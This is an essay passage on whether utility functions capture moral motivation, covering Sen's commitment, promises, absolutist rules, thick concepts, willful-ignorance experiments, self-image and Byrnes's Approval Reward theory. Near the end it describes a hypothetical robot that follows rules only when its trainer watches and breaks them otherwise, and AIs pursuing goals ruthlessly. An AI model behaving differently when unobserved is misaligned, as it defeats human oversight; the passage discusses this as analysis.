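Commitment is harder to define. Sen first suggested that a committed person chooses something she believes will leave her worse off than another available option. But a shopkeeper who gives correct change because she is honest may also keep her customers by doing so. Sen therefore included cases in which the person would have done the same thing even if it had not been best for her. Peacock concludes that commitment depends on the person's reason for choosing, not on how the choice affects her welfare. An observer who sees only that the shopkeeper gives correct change can't tell whether she is acting from commitment.

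Commitments aren't always admirable. Sen's examples include telling the truth and working hard, but also loyalty to a family, a profession or a class, and a loyal person may make sacrifices for a bad cause.

### Acting on someone else's goal

Sen later separated three assumptions that economists had combined under the name of self-interest. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, sets them out as follows, though the examples here are new:

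| Assumption | What it means | Someone who doesn't fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | A person's welfare depends only on what she consumes | A mother who is miserable because her son is ill |
| Self-welfare goal | A person's only goal is her own welfare | A donor who gives to famine relief and doesn't expect to feel better for it |
| Self-goal choice | A person always chooses what serves her own goals | Disputed |

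The rational-agent model doesn't need the first two assumptions, as the example of the father who gave up his holiday for his daughter's music lessons shows. So commitment is a serious problem for the model only if it can violate the third assumption.

In his 2005 paper "Construing Sen on Commitment", Philip Pettit distinguished commitments that modify a person's goals from commitments that displace them. Suppose a woman campaigns for a new library that her neighbours want. If their enthusiasm has led her to want it too, their goal has modified hers. If she campaigns without wanting it herself, their goal has displaced hers.

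Pettit accepted the first kind of commitment but thought the second made no sense. To act intentionally is to try to achieve something, and whatever the woman is trying to achieve is one of her goals. If she campaigns for her neighbours' sake, she has the goal of helping them get what they want. Cudd presents the objection as a dilemma. Either the commitment moves her from outside, like a puppet, and she isn't really acting, or it moves her from inside and is one of her goals.

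Sen stood by the more radical view. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he wrote that people can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he gave the example of an airline passenger in a window seat who is enjoying the sun. The man next to her asks her to pull down the shade so that he can see his computer game. She thinks the game is a silly waste of his time, but she does as he asks. Sen thought she was letting her neighbour pursue his goal without making it her own.

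Pettit's supporters can say that the passenger's goal was to be considerate. In a broad sense of "goal" this is trivially true, because she lowered the shade on purpose. In a narrower sense, a goal is something a person would look for ways to bring about. After lowering the shade, she doesn't offer the man tips on the game or look for other people's shades to lower, so Sen seems to be right that she has no goal, in this narrower sense, that he should play.

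Others have defended Sen by changing the idea of a goal or an agent. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) includes the argument that Pettit's objection applies only to individual goals, because people also have shared goals that don't reduce to individual ones. Two people singing a duet might have such a goal, since they are trying to do something that "we" do. But each singer still seems to have the goal of singing her own part.

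Cudd instead proposes that some commitments are tacit. Her character Anil might choose a mango to impress his girlfriend with authentic Indian cooking, or because he habitually cooks the food of his homeland. In the second case he follows a norm without thinking about it, and Cudd counts this as agency even though he isn't pursuing a goal of his own. This may describe many social habits well, but it doesn't help much with Sen's best examples, because the passenger knows exactly what she is doing and why.

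### Goals that people act as if they had

Sen also tried to explain why a rational person might act on goals she doesn't have. His main example was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose the payoffs, measured by what each player really wants, are 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, cheating brings a player 1 more than cooperating, so two players who follow their own preferences end up with 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

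Now suppose both players act as if taking advantage of a cooperative partner were worth only 2. Each will then cooperate if she expects the other to, because 3 is more than 2. Both end up with 3 by their real preferences, which haven't changed. Sen suggested that people can rank whole sets of preferences, and that a person's morality may consist partly in which preferences she thinks it would be best to have or act on.

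The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asked why it would be rational to act on preferences one doesn't have. Cudd answers for Sen that the players satisfy their own preferences better by acting on such preferences. But this is only true of the two players together. A player who is sure that the other will cooperate gets 4 by cheating and 3 by acting on the borrowed preferences. She has a good reason to want everyone to act on them, but she still needs a reason to do so herself. Sen's answer was that such reasons come from living in a community, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the payoffs.

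How much this matters to the rational-agent model depends on what utility is. If a utility function only summarises choices, the player who cooperates has a function that assigns 3 to cooperating and 2 to cheating, and she is not merely acting as if she had it. If the function represents what she wants, Sen needs two functions, one to predict what she does and another to measure how well things turned out for her.

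Sen's statements about maximising support two readings. In 1986 he wrote that a reflective person might not maximise any single quantity when she takes everything into account. In 2001 he told Anderson that she had misunderstood him and that maximising could cover more than she thought. Cudd considers both readings and sides with those who think that goal-displacing commitments don't fit the maximising framework.

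### Writing a promise into a utility function

Rules are a better test of the model than favours to strangers, because it is easier to predict what someone who follows a rule will do. Suppose a woman keeps her promise to visit her aunt today, even though by breaking it she could prevent five other promises from being broken later.

In their simplest models, researchers who study learning systems often assume that the value of a course of action is the sum of the rewards at each moment, and that each reward depends only on the current state and the current act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this makes it hard to express the desire to keep a promise. Giving Tom £20 on Friday fulfils a promise made on Monday only if there was one, so the description of Friday has to include a record of Monday. A utility function that scores whole histories does not have this problem.

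The simplest function of this kind subtracts 1 for each broken promise. Breaking today's promise scores −1 and keeping it scores −5, so she should break it. This function suits someone who wants as few broken promises as possible, which is different from keeping one's word.

If the five later promises are other people's, we can solve the problem with a function that refers to her specifically. A promise she breaks counts −10, and a promise someone else breaks counts −1. Breaking her promise then scores −10 and keeping it scores −5, so she visits her aunt. Her friend's function would be the same, except that the −10 would apply to promises the friend breaks.

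Campbell Brown argued in "Consequentialize This" (2011) that not every moral theory can be restated as a theory about producing the best outcomes. On his definition, a theory of that kind must use one ranking of outcomes for everybody, but a rule that tells each person to keep her own promises needs a different ranking for each person. Allowing different rankings is a large concession in ethics, but the rational-agent model already lets each person have her own utility function. Peacock sees a connection between this dependence on who is acting and Sen's idea of commitment.

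If the five later promises are her own, it isn't enough for the function to refer to her, because keeping today's promise would score −50 and breaking it −10. The function also has to refer to the time, for example by counting −10 for a promise she breaks now and −1 for one she breaks later. Keeping today's promise then scores −5, so she visits her aunt, as before.

Suppose a utility function assigns −10 to a promise the agent breaks now and −1 to any other broken promise. On Monday, she can arrange to break one promise on Tuesday, which would prevent five from being broken on Wednesday. The arrangement scores −1 and the alternative scores −5, so she makes it. On Tuesday, going through with it scores −10 and backing out scores −5, so she backs out. Her ranking has reversed even though she has learned nothing new. To represent her choices, we need a different function for each day, or one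 whose outcomes include facts about when she is choosing.

A defender can add that making the arrangement on Monday is also a kind of bad faith and penalize it. That might be true of her. But we would know which penalties to add only because we already knew the rule she was following. The function would restate that rule in numbers, and the rule would still explain her choice.

Unlike the rule, the number 10 implies that she would break a promise today to prevent 11 broken promises later. If some number would be enough to make her do this, as is probably true of many people, a utility function may describe her better than a rule without exceptions.

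### When a breach is only probable

Some people say that nothing would make them break a promise. Giving a broken promise a utility of minus infinity is the obvious way to represent them, but it fails once there is any uncertainty. Suppose a woman promises to meet a friend for lunch, and there is perhaps a one in a million chance that she will forget. One millionth of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so the model implies that she should never promise anything. If every option carries some small chance of a breach, they all score minus infinity and the function can't rank them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition rules out such values partly for this reason.

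Frank Jackson and Michael Smith examined a related problem in "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Under an absolutist rule, shooting him is permissible if he means to kill them and forbidden if he is innocent. Nobody on the scene can be certain which he is. If any chance of innocence forbids the shot, the rule will almost never allow anyone to defend the ten.

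The natural alternative is a threshold, such as a rule that forbids shooting when the chance of innocence is above 5%. Suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule allows shooting each skier when the two are considered separately. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

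An absolutist can reply that the rule applies to each shot separately, and that nobody has to add the risks together. This view is coherent, but someone who maximises expected utility can't hold it, because she has to give a value to the whole plan of shooting both. She could use a very large finite penalty instead. Her ranking of such plans would then be consistent, but she would have to admit that enough lives could outweigh the rule. Whether anyone really refuses to trade a value for any amount of something else is a separate question, which psychologists have studied under the name of sacred values.

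### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a different objection, which would apply even if we could find all of these numbers. They argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons, which they state using concepts like honesty, helpfulness, beauty and health. Philosophers call such concepts "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls an act cruel, for example, is saying that it caused suffering and also condemning it. "Preferable" is a thin concept, because calling one thing preferable to another ranks it higher without explaining why.

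Suppose two managers both rank Ana above Ben for a job. The first values honesty and has noticed that Ana never lies, while the second values loyalty and has noticed that she always defends the firm. Then Carla, who reported her last employer for fraud, applies. The first manager ranks her at the top and the second ranks her at the bottom. We could have predicted this from their reasons, but not from their rankings of Ana and Ben.

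The best reply for defenders of the rational-agent model is to include the concepts in the utility function. The first manager's utility might be 9 times a candidate's honesty plus her loyalty, and the second's might be the reverse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this reply but think it isn't quite enough. They object that it assumes people can always trade one value against another, and that these concepts aren't features an observer can detect directly. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act made it easier. To judge whether a research paper is novel, she has to compare it with everything the field already knew.

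They therefore divide a decision into three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately under each concept, then combines these judgements into an ordering as far as she can, and then chooses. They don't assume she goes through all three stages every time, since the result can become a habit.

The second complaint is weaker than the first as an objection to utility functions. A function can use a judgement as an input even if making that judgement takes a lot of thought. If their weights are fixed, the managers maximise utility in the same sense that the cellist did when she divided her week. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do show that the function can't replace the concepts, since someone who didn't know what loyalty was could not apply the formula to Carla.

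This has practical consequences for people who try to build human values into AI systems. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them.

### Fitting a function to generosity

Experimenters have tested how well a utility function can describe moral behaviour. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) compared 526 possible functions. The 73 participants, all students, played a series of simple games in groups of four to eight. In each game, one player had eight seconds to choose between two ways of paying herself and another player, who had no say. Each payment was a random whole number of points from 1 to 5, so there were 625 possible games. Players also took turns predicting what others would choose.

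One of the candidate functions was

U = aS^γ + bO^γ − e × (how far I am behind)^γ − g × (how far I am ahead)^γ.

S is the chooser's own payoff and O is the other player's. The weights a and b measure how much she cares about each, e measures her dislike of having less, and g measures her dislike of having more. The exponent γ determines whether large amounts count for more or less than their size would suggest.

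Suppose a is 0.9, b is 0.1 and γ is 1, and she can either take 5 points and leave the other player with 1, or split the points equally so that each gets 4. The equal split scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4. The unequal one scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 − 4g = 4.6 − 4g. If g is 0.1, the unequal split scores 4.2 and she takes the 5 points, but if g is 0.2, it scores 3.8 and she splits equally.

Stanley and colleagues generated the 526 functions by switching 17 features on and off, and penalised functions with more adjustable numbers because such functions can fit almost anything. When they tested the method on simulated players whose function they knew, it identified the right one whenever each player had played more than 76 games.

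The winning function had seven adjustable numbers. Most people gave a stranger's payoff some positive weight, but gave their own about nine times as much. They disliked being ahead more than they disliked being behind, which is the opposite of what economists have usually found. In their early predictions, though, they assumed that other players would mind being behind more.

Stanley and colleagues show what the rational-agent model can do. They searched widely, corrected for complexity and found a function that describes unselfish choices as well as selfish ones. But all 526 candidate functions depend only on how much each person gets, so the comparison couldn't have shown that a rule or a promise mattered. They deliberately set aside norms, intentions and self-image, and kept their instructions free of moral language. The weight g, which they call "guilt", measures only a dislike of having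 more than someone else. Describing a person who felt no guilt about having more, but a great deal about having lied to get it, would take a different function.

### Moral words and costly rules

Other experimenters have kept the payoffs fixed and changed the words. Valerio Capraro and Andrea Vanzo, in "The Power of Moral Words" (2019), asked 567 people to decide whether they or a stranger would get $0.50, with nothing for the other. The experimenters described the options in six ways, with words ranging from "steal" to "donate". People's willingness to give up the money depended on the word. A second group of 221 people rated how right or wrong each word sounded, and their ratings explained the differences in the first group's choices.

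In "Do the Right Thing" (2018), Capraro and David Rand had participants choose between an option that paid everyone equally and one with a larger total. For some people, the instructions presented the equal option as morally right, and for others, the larger total. Participants also played either a game in which they could give money to a stranger or a prisoner's dilemma. Those who were generous in these games tended to choose whichever option was labelled moral. If they had been generous because they liked equality, they should have chosen the equal option under either label. Capraro and Rand concluded that such people are motivated by a general preference for doing what they think is right.

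No function of the payoffs can fit these results, because the payoffs were the same under every label. A defender of the model can say that "stealing 50 cents" and "taking 50 cents" are different outcomes, but this reply is more awkward than it was for the last apple, because here only the name changes. Someone who noticed that both descriptions referred to the same act would have a reason to treat them alike. The label may also have changed people's beliefs, such as what they thought the experimenter expected or how others would judge them, in which case the model can account for the results.

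Capraro, Joseph Halpern and Matjaž Perc reviewed many such studies in "From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences" (2024). They argue that economists are moving towards theories that keep the utility function but make it depend partly on the language used to describe an action, rather than only on outcomes.

In "Norms Make Preferences Social" (2016), Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov had each participant guide a figure across a computer screen past five traffic lights. The instructions said that the rule was to wait at each red light until it turned green. Waiting cost the participant money and helped nobody, and walking on carried no penalty. Many people waited anyway. Those who waited longer also tended to give more to strangers in a separate game, and groups of rule-followers kept up their contributions to a common fund better than other groups did.

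Waiting at a pointless red light benefits nobody, so people who do it aren't acting out of sympathy. If the same people are generous, some of their generosity may also come from following a rule about sharing. The experiment can't rule out other explanations, such as a wish to please the experimenter, which could affect both tasks.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov consider their results compatible with utility functions. They propose one in which a person's utility is her money minus a weighted penalty for departing from the norm, where the weight measures how much she cares about norms. Suppose waiting at the lights costs 2 euros and ignoring them carries a penalty of 1. Someone with a weight of 3 will wait, while someone with a weight of 1 will walk on. The function predicts that the first person will also walk on once waiting costs her more than 3 euros, which an experimenter could test. But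 the function doesn't specify the norm itself, so in their study they identified it by asking people what they thought was appropriate.

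## The case that concern for self-image changes what a goal is

Someone who waits at a red light when waiting helps nobody may be protecting her opinion of herself. She thinks of herself as a person who follows rules, and crossing would be evidence that she isn't. Several economists have added this motive to the utility function. Other writers doubt that it belongs there, because a person who cares about her self-image also has views about which goals she ought to have.

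### Identity in the utility function

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, start from social categories such as "man" and "woman". Each category comes with prescriptions, which are ideas about what its members should be like and how they should behave. In their model, a person's utility is

U = U(a, b, I),

where a is what she does, b is what other people do, and I is her identity or self-image. Her identity is in turn

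I = I(a, b; c, e, P).

Here c is the set of categories she puts herself and others in, e is her characteristics, and P is the prescriptions. She gains identity when her characteristics and actions match the prescriptions, and loses it when they don't.

Concern for self-image could explain why graduates give money to their old university when another charity could do more with it. It could also explain why female trial lawyers in one study had mixed feelings about their work. They thought of themselves as women, but felt that a good lawyer had to act like a man.

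Other people's acts can also affect a person's self-image. Akerlof and Kranton cite a study of a power plant where male coal handlers tossed a female colleague back and forth and tried to push her onto a conveyor belt. They suggest that a woman doing a "man's" job makes some men feel less masculine, and that the men harass her to regain their sense of masculinity. In their own telephone survey, they described a carpenter whose male co-worker baited and teased her, and 84% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that he felt less masculine. But the survey measured which explanations people find plausible, and the co-worker may have had other motives.

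Akerlof and Kranton, like Friedman, don't assume that people know what they are maximising. Their change to the rational-agent model is also smaller than it looks. If a woman takes her categories and the prescriptions as given, her identity depends only on what she and others do. We can then substitute the formula for I into the formula for U to get a function of acts alone. Giving to her old university and giving to a hospital are then different outcomes, just as taking the last apple and taking one of two were for the polite guest.

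The model is less familiar when people choose their categories, as Akerlof and Kranton think they can to some extent. A woman who decides to become a Marine is also deciding which acts will make her feel good about herself from then on.

### Giving as evidence about oneself

In "Self-Signaling and Diagnostic Utility in Everyday Decision Making" (2003), Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec connected self-image to a person's own character, which she may not fully know. They gave each act two kinds of value: outcome utility, which comes from the act's results, and diagnostic utility, which is the pleasure or pain of what she learns about herself by doing it.

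Suppose a gift costs 10. Helping the recipient is worth 8 to a generous person and 4 to a selfish one, so neither would give for the recipient's sake alone. Now suppose that each of them would also value thinking of herself as generous, instead of selfish, at 5:

| | Generous person | Selfish person |
|---|---|---|
| Value of helping | 8 | 4 |
| Cost of the gift | −10 | −10 |
| Total without self-image | −2 | −6 |
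| Value of thinking herself generous | 5 | 5 |
| Total with self-image | 3 | −1 |

Generous people give and selfish people don't, so a person who gives is right to conclude that she is generous.

Bodner and Prelec considered both people who take their own acts at face value and people who allow for having wanted to impress themselves. Suppose a selfish person loses 6 by giving, and being sure she is generous is worth 7 to her. If she takes her gift at face value, she gains 1 by giving. But once selfish people give too, a gift is weaker evidence of generosity. If half of all people are generous and everyone makes the right allowance, selfish people will give one time in six. Out of every 12 people, 6 generous ones and 1 selfish one give, so a giver has a 6/7 chance of being generous. Her self-image is then worth 6/7 × 7 = 6, which equals what a selfish person loses by giving, so selfish people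 are indifferent between giving and not giving.

In "Identity, Morals, and Taboos" (2011), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole gave a plausible explanation of how people can learn about themselves from their own choices. When people act, they have some sense of how much they care, but later they mostly remember what they did. A gift today is therefore an investment in what the giver will later believe about herself.

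A woman who is certain that she is generous learns nothing from giving, so the gift in the table is worth only 8 − 10 = −2 to her, and she keeps her money. An equally generous woman who is unsure of her generosity gives. Akerlof and Kranton's formula doesn't have this effect built in, because identity in their model depends on how well a person fits her categories, not on how sure she is of her character.

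### Why self-image is an unusual thing to want

In the gift example, the giver's utility depends on what she believes about herself, and that belief depends on what other kinds of people would have done in her place. The same gift to the same recipient gives her less utility if she learns that selfish people often make such gifts.

A defender of the rational-agent model can include the belief in the outcome, as in "giving and thinking myself generous". A person's choices may then fit a utility function, but her utilities become hard to measure in the usual way. We found out how much a woman valued teaching by offering her lotteries between flying and clerking. We can't offer her a lottery with a 70% chance of thinking herself generous, because she will draw conclusions about herself from whichever option she picks. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require her to rank every such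 lottery.

There is also a way to test for this kind of motive. In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a standard rational agent. Once she has the information, she can still do whatever she would have done without it, so she can't do worse on average, and she does better if the information sometimes changes her choice. The proof assumes that learning something doesn't itself affect her utility. Someone who turns down free and relevant information is therefore either making a mistake or cares about what she believes. (In a contest, an opponent might also exploit the fact that she knows something, but this doesn't arise when nobody reacts to what she learns.)

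### People who choose not to look

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, gave people an opportunity to turn down information of this kind. Each participant chose between option A, which paid her $6, and option B, which paid her $5. Her choice also affected another participant, in one of two equally likely ways:

| | The chooser gets | The other gets, if their interests conflict | The other gets, if their interests agree |
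|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| **Option B** | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The chooser could click a button to find out which column of payments applied to the other participant, or she could choose without looking.

Suppose she values a dollar for the other participant half as much as a dollar for herself. If their interests conflict, A is worth 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 to her and B is worth 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. If their interests align, A is worth 8.5 and B is worth 5.5. Without looking, her best choice is A, which is worth 7.5 on average. If she looks, she can take B when there is a conflict and A when there isn't, for an average of 8. So the information is worth 50 cents to her. A person who cares only about her own money will take A in any case, so the information neither helps nor harms her.

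In the experiment, 44% of participants chose without looking. Only about a quarter of a separate group took A when they knew their interests conflicted with the other participant's, so some of the people who stayed ignorant would probably have chosen the fair option if they had known the payments from the start.

Self-image can explain this. Suppose a woman doesn't care about the other participant's money, but values thinking of herself as fair at $2. If she looks and finds no conflict, she takes A and still thinks of herself as fair, for a total of $6 + $2 = $8. If she finds a conflict, she can take $6 and lose that self-image, or take $5 and keep it, which is better because it totals $7. Looking is worth $7.50 on average. If she doesn't look, she gets $8, minus any damage to her self-image from having avoided the question. As long as the damage is less than 50 cents, she is better off not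 knowing.

*Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) develops a fuller model along these lines, in which ignorance makes it harder for a person to tell from her choice what she really cares about, and helps her go on believing that she would have acted well if she had known. Choosing to be ignorant is itself evidence of selfishness, but it is weaker evidence than knowingly taking $6 and leaving someone else with $1, because some people who choose fairly when they know the facts also don't look.

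Their explanation implies that people should be more willing to look at the other person's payments once the information can no longer undermine an excuse. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), reports that many people looked after making their decision. This is hard to explain if they were simply uninterested.

### How common it is, and how much self-image explains

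Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) confirmed the result with a double-blind design. Grossman and Hua's review, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025), added up the results of 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) had stayed ignorant. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Ignorance by choice* (2023), put the figure at 40% and found that this ignorance lowered altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points.

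The rate of ignorance varied widely around these averages, from 16% to 73% across the 14 studies. Grossman and Hua report that people look more often when information is cheap or fairness costs them little, and less often when they are in a hurry. Small changes to the screen also matter. In one study, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively between looking and not looking, and fell further when looking was the default.

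Both self-image and laziness could explain the effect of the default. Someone who actively chooses ignorance has a weaker excuse than someone who never clicked a button, and she also saves no effort. Laziness can't be the whole explanation, though, because in some studies people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money.

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, better separated self-image from other motives by repeating the experiment with a control group in which the chooser's payment went to a third person. Choosers in this group could look at the payments and pick whatever they considered fair at no cost to themselves. They had no selfish choice to excuse, so any who didn't look must have had a reason other than protecting their self-image.

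Many people in the control group still didn't look. Across four studies with 4,626 participants, Exley and Kessler found that image concerns explained at most 19% to 34% of the ignorance in the original version of the experiment. If 45 out of 100 people stay ignorant, image concerns explain the choice of at most about 9 to 15 of them. Most participants were online workers playing for a tenth of the original payments, but one study used 222 students and the original amounts.

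Earlier researchers usually compared the share of people who stayed ignorant with the share who chose selfishly when they knew the payments, and attributed the difference to self-image. Exley and Kessler show that this comparison can be wrong in both directions. It can miss a selfish person who avoids the information to feel less selfish, even though knowing it wouldn't change what she does. It can also wrongly count a fair-minded person as protecting her self-image when she skips the button out of confusion and then takes the extra dollar. Overall, Exley and Kessler's estimate of the effect of self-image was less than half of what the older method implied.

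They suggest several explanations for the rest. Laziness fits the rational-agent model, since clicking to get the information takes a little effort. Inattention and confusion are mistakes. But some people may dislike finding out that they can't have the result they hoped for, which is another case of caring about what one believes, though it doesn't involve self-image.

A few people seem to avoid information for the opposite reason. Grossman and Hua describe studies in which some participants didn't look at the payments because they wanted to commit themselves to helping. Such cases are rare and often disappear when researchers slightly change the wording or the incentives.

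The experiments show that self-image affects what some people want to know, and Exley and Kessler found the effect in all four of their studies. But the fact that nearly half of people turn down free information is not good evidence that nearly half are protecting their self-image.

### Wanting to want something

The models discussed so far treat a good self-image as one more thing a person wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) describes a different way people judge themselves. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire, as when someone who wants a cigarette also wants to stop wanting cigarettes.

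Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants to act on his desire to stay off it. If he takes the drug, he feels that the craving has overpowered him. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought that a wanton lacks something essential to being a person, even if he is very good at working out how to get what he wants.

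A utility function can partly represent the unwilling addict. If the outcomes include his own cravings, it can rank being free of them above having them, and so predict that he will pay for treatment. It is harder to explain why he has this preference. If he only wanted the drug, he would have a reason to go on wanting it, because people who want something are more likely to get it. He may want to be rid of the craving because it threatens his job, which is an ordinary reason that fits the model. But people also want to be rid of desires that do them very little harm, such as a taste for trashy novels.

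### Byrnes's theory of Approval Reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that most second-order desires come from a wish for approval. By reward he means a learning signal, which differs from utility. Pain and eating when hungry trigger such signals, and Byrnes proposes that other people's feelings do too. A woman talking to her friend Zoe feels good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if Zoe seems displeased. He calls this signal Approval Reward.

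Byrnes thinks the signal spreads from real encounters to imagined ones. The woman gets a weaker version of it when she pictures what Zoe would think of her, so her thoughts and plans can trigger the signal even if she never acts on them and Zoe never finds out.

Byrnes imagines someone who trains a robot by secretly pressing a reward button whenever the robot follows a rule. He expects that the robot will come to want its trainer to notice it following rules, but will break them when nobody is watching. The button depends on what the trainer sees, whereas a person's Approval Reward also depends on what she is thinking, so she can feel proud of following a rule when she is alone and ashamed of planning to break it.

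The theory also gives a different account of patience. Byrnes thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually enjoys saving, even though she seems to be accepting something unpleasant now for something pleasant later. She is proud of her plan, and she tells her friends about it or imagines telling them. Similarly, an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she wants to become a doctor enjoys being someone who is going to be a doctor. She has never been a doctor, so that experience can't have reinforced her choice.

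People often feel that their real desires have a different source than their urges. A child may want candy and wish she didn't, or hate homework and wish she liked it. Byrnes thinks this feeling is partly right. In his view, the desires people endorse come mainly from Approval Reward, and most other reward signals produce what people experience as urges.

If someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone, and her friends admire people who spend time outdoors, she will probably think of walking as what she really wants, and complain that she skipped her walk because she is addicted to a silly book. If they admire people who read, she will complain that restlessness kept her from her book. Byrnes expects her friends' opinions to affect which desire she tries to strengthen by willpower and which she would remove if she could.

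Byrnes explains in the same way why people often accept that their values will change. An agent that only wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that desire, because losing it would make a cure less likely. But if a person endorses whatever desires her friends would admire, and they admire people who grow and keep an open mind, she has no such reason to keep her present desires. This doesn't settle whether letting one's values change is irrational. Byrnes also notes that, as an exception, someone who wants to impress a particular person next year does have a reason to keep that goal until then.

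Byrnes sees no way, under common assumptions, to fit Approval Reward into a utility maximiser and get the effects we see in people. He accepts that a utility maximiser can have several wants. If its utility, much like the cellist's, is the sum of the logarithms of two goals, it will divide its time between them without wanting to get rid of either. He thinks this is quite unlike the inner struggle of someone trying to stop wanting candy.

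He goes too far if he means that no utility function could represent such a person, since a function can score her thoughts as well as her acts. But someone who maximised such a function would look for the easiest way to get a high score. She could, for example, imagine friends who approve of everything she does, and stop trying to be honest or brave.

### Can people cheat the signal?

Some of Byrnes's readers asked whether a person could do just that. One suggested that the signal is hard to cheat because we can't edit our own minds and other people are hard to fool. Another, who had been "pathologically selfless", claimed to have done it by deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character. This reader soon began to feel proud of selfish acts, something that had almost never happened before, and described the result as a mess in which some of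 the old selfless morality survived alongside the new motives.

One anonymous report is weak evidence, but milder versions of what it describes are common. People drop friends who disapprove of them and find others who don't. Participants who avoid finding out whether they are hurting someone also keep a good opinion of themselves without earning it. These shortcuts support the idea that people care about approval, but most people don't take them nearly as far as they could. A defender of the rational-agent model can explain this by saying that people also want to be good, not just to feel that others would approve of them. Byrnes would answer that the wish to be good is itself something other people admire.

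### What is known about the brain

Byrnes's description of people's behaviour is easier to check than his account of what causes it. He proposes that a small circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two old regions deep in the brain, produces Approval Reward. He suggests that one group of cells there is active when a person thinks about a friend and another when she thinks about an enemy, and that each group suppresses the other. Cells that control hunger are known to work this way, with one group active in hungry animals and another in full ones. But nobody has identified the social cells, as Byrnes acknowledges. His claim that Approval Reward probably affects people thousands of times a day is also a guess.

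There are other explanations of why people follow norms when nobody is watching. Many evolutionary theorists think that humans inherit mental mechanisms specifically for learning and enforcing social rules. For example, they note that three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something the "wrong" way, and that six-year-olds will give something up to punish a child who shares unfairly. Heyes (2024) argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that the inherited part consists of general learning processes that many species use for many purposes. On her view, children acquire the specifically human part, such as the ability to reason about rules and comment on them, from the people around them.

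Byrnes's theory lies between the two. On his account, Approval Reward is inborn and social, but people learn from others which acts deserve approval, such as being honest or wearing baggy jeans. If Heyes is right, ordinary learning from praise and punishment might produce much of what Byrnes attributes to a special circuit. She complains that the two sides of the older debate rarely talk to each other and that nobody tests their theories against each other.

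Byrnes also says that approval leads people to enforce norms, because someone who criticises liars shows her friends that she values honesty. A reader pointed out that criticising liars wins approval only if people already know that those who value honesty criticise liars. If nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would expect to gain approval by doing so, and the practice would never start.

Byrnes replied that norm enforcement probably starts with anger. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. When Beth pushes for sushi, Alice gets angry and starts to treat her as an enemy. Everyone who sees many such quarrels learns that people get angry at those who support things they dislike. A girl who has learned this can impress a friend who loves honesty by getting angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes admitted that he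 hadn't worked out the first step in detail. His reply also means that the desire for approval can't explain norm enforcement without another motive.

Byrnes expects that powerful AI systems of the kinds he thinks likely will lack Approval Reward unless someone deliberately builds it in. Without it, he expects them to pursue their goals far more ruthlessly than most people do.

### Steering by an identity

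The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives self-image an even larger role. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he proposes describing people's goals in terms of goal-models. A goal-model represents how someone wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how she thinks it is. He admits the idea is at an early stage, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is.

Ngo thinks a utility function can score almost any world, but usually only by simple features, such as how much people consume. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together. She may not be able to say how far another cathedral falls short of her ideal, or whether she would prefer a 30% chance of one imperfect design to a 60% chance of another. Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions. She keeps making whatever change seems to bring the building closer to what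 she has in mind.

He compares this to a rocket locked on to a target. The rocket's guidance system repeatedly checks whether the rocket is on course and corrects any error, without calculating how bad it would be to miss by various distances. But people can't pursue every goal this way. A high-school student who hopes to run a large company is too far from her goal, so she first has to choose among plans by how likely they are to work.

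This looks like ordinary rational choice, but Ngo asks where she gets the standards by which she chooses. He suggests that here too she is steering towards a picture of herself. People have ideas such as "I'm a good person", "I'm successful" or "people love me". They choose goals and plans consistent with these ideas and avoid evidence that the ideas are false. In his view, people pursue their other goals within this constant effort to maintain an identity.

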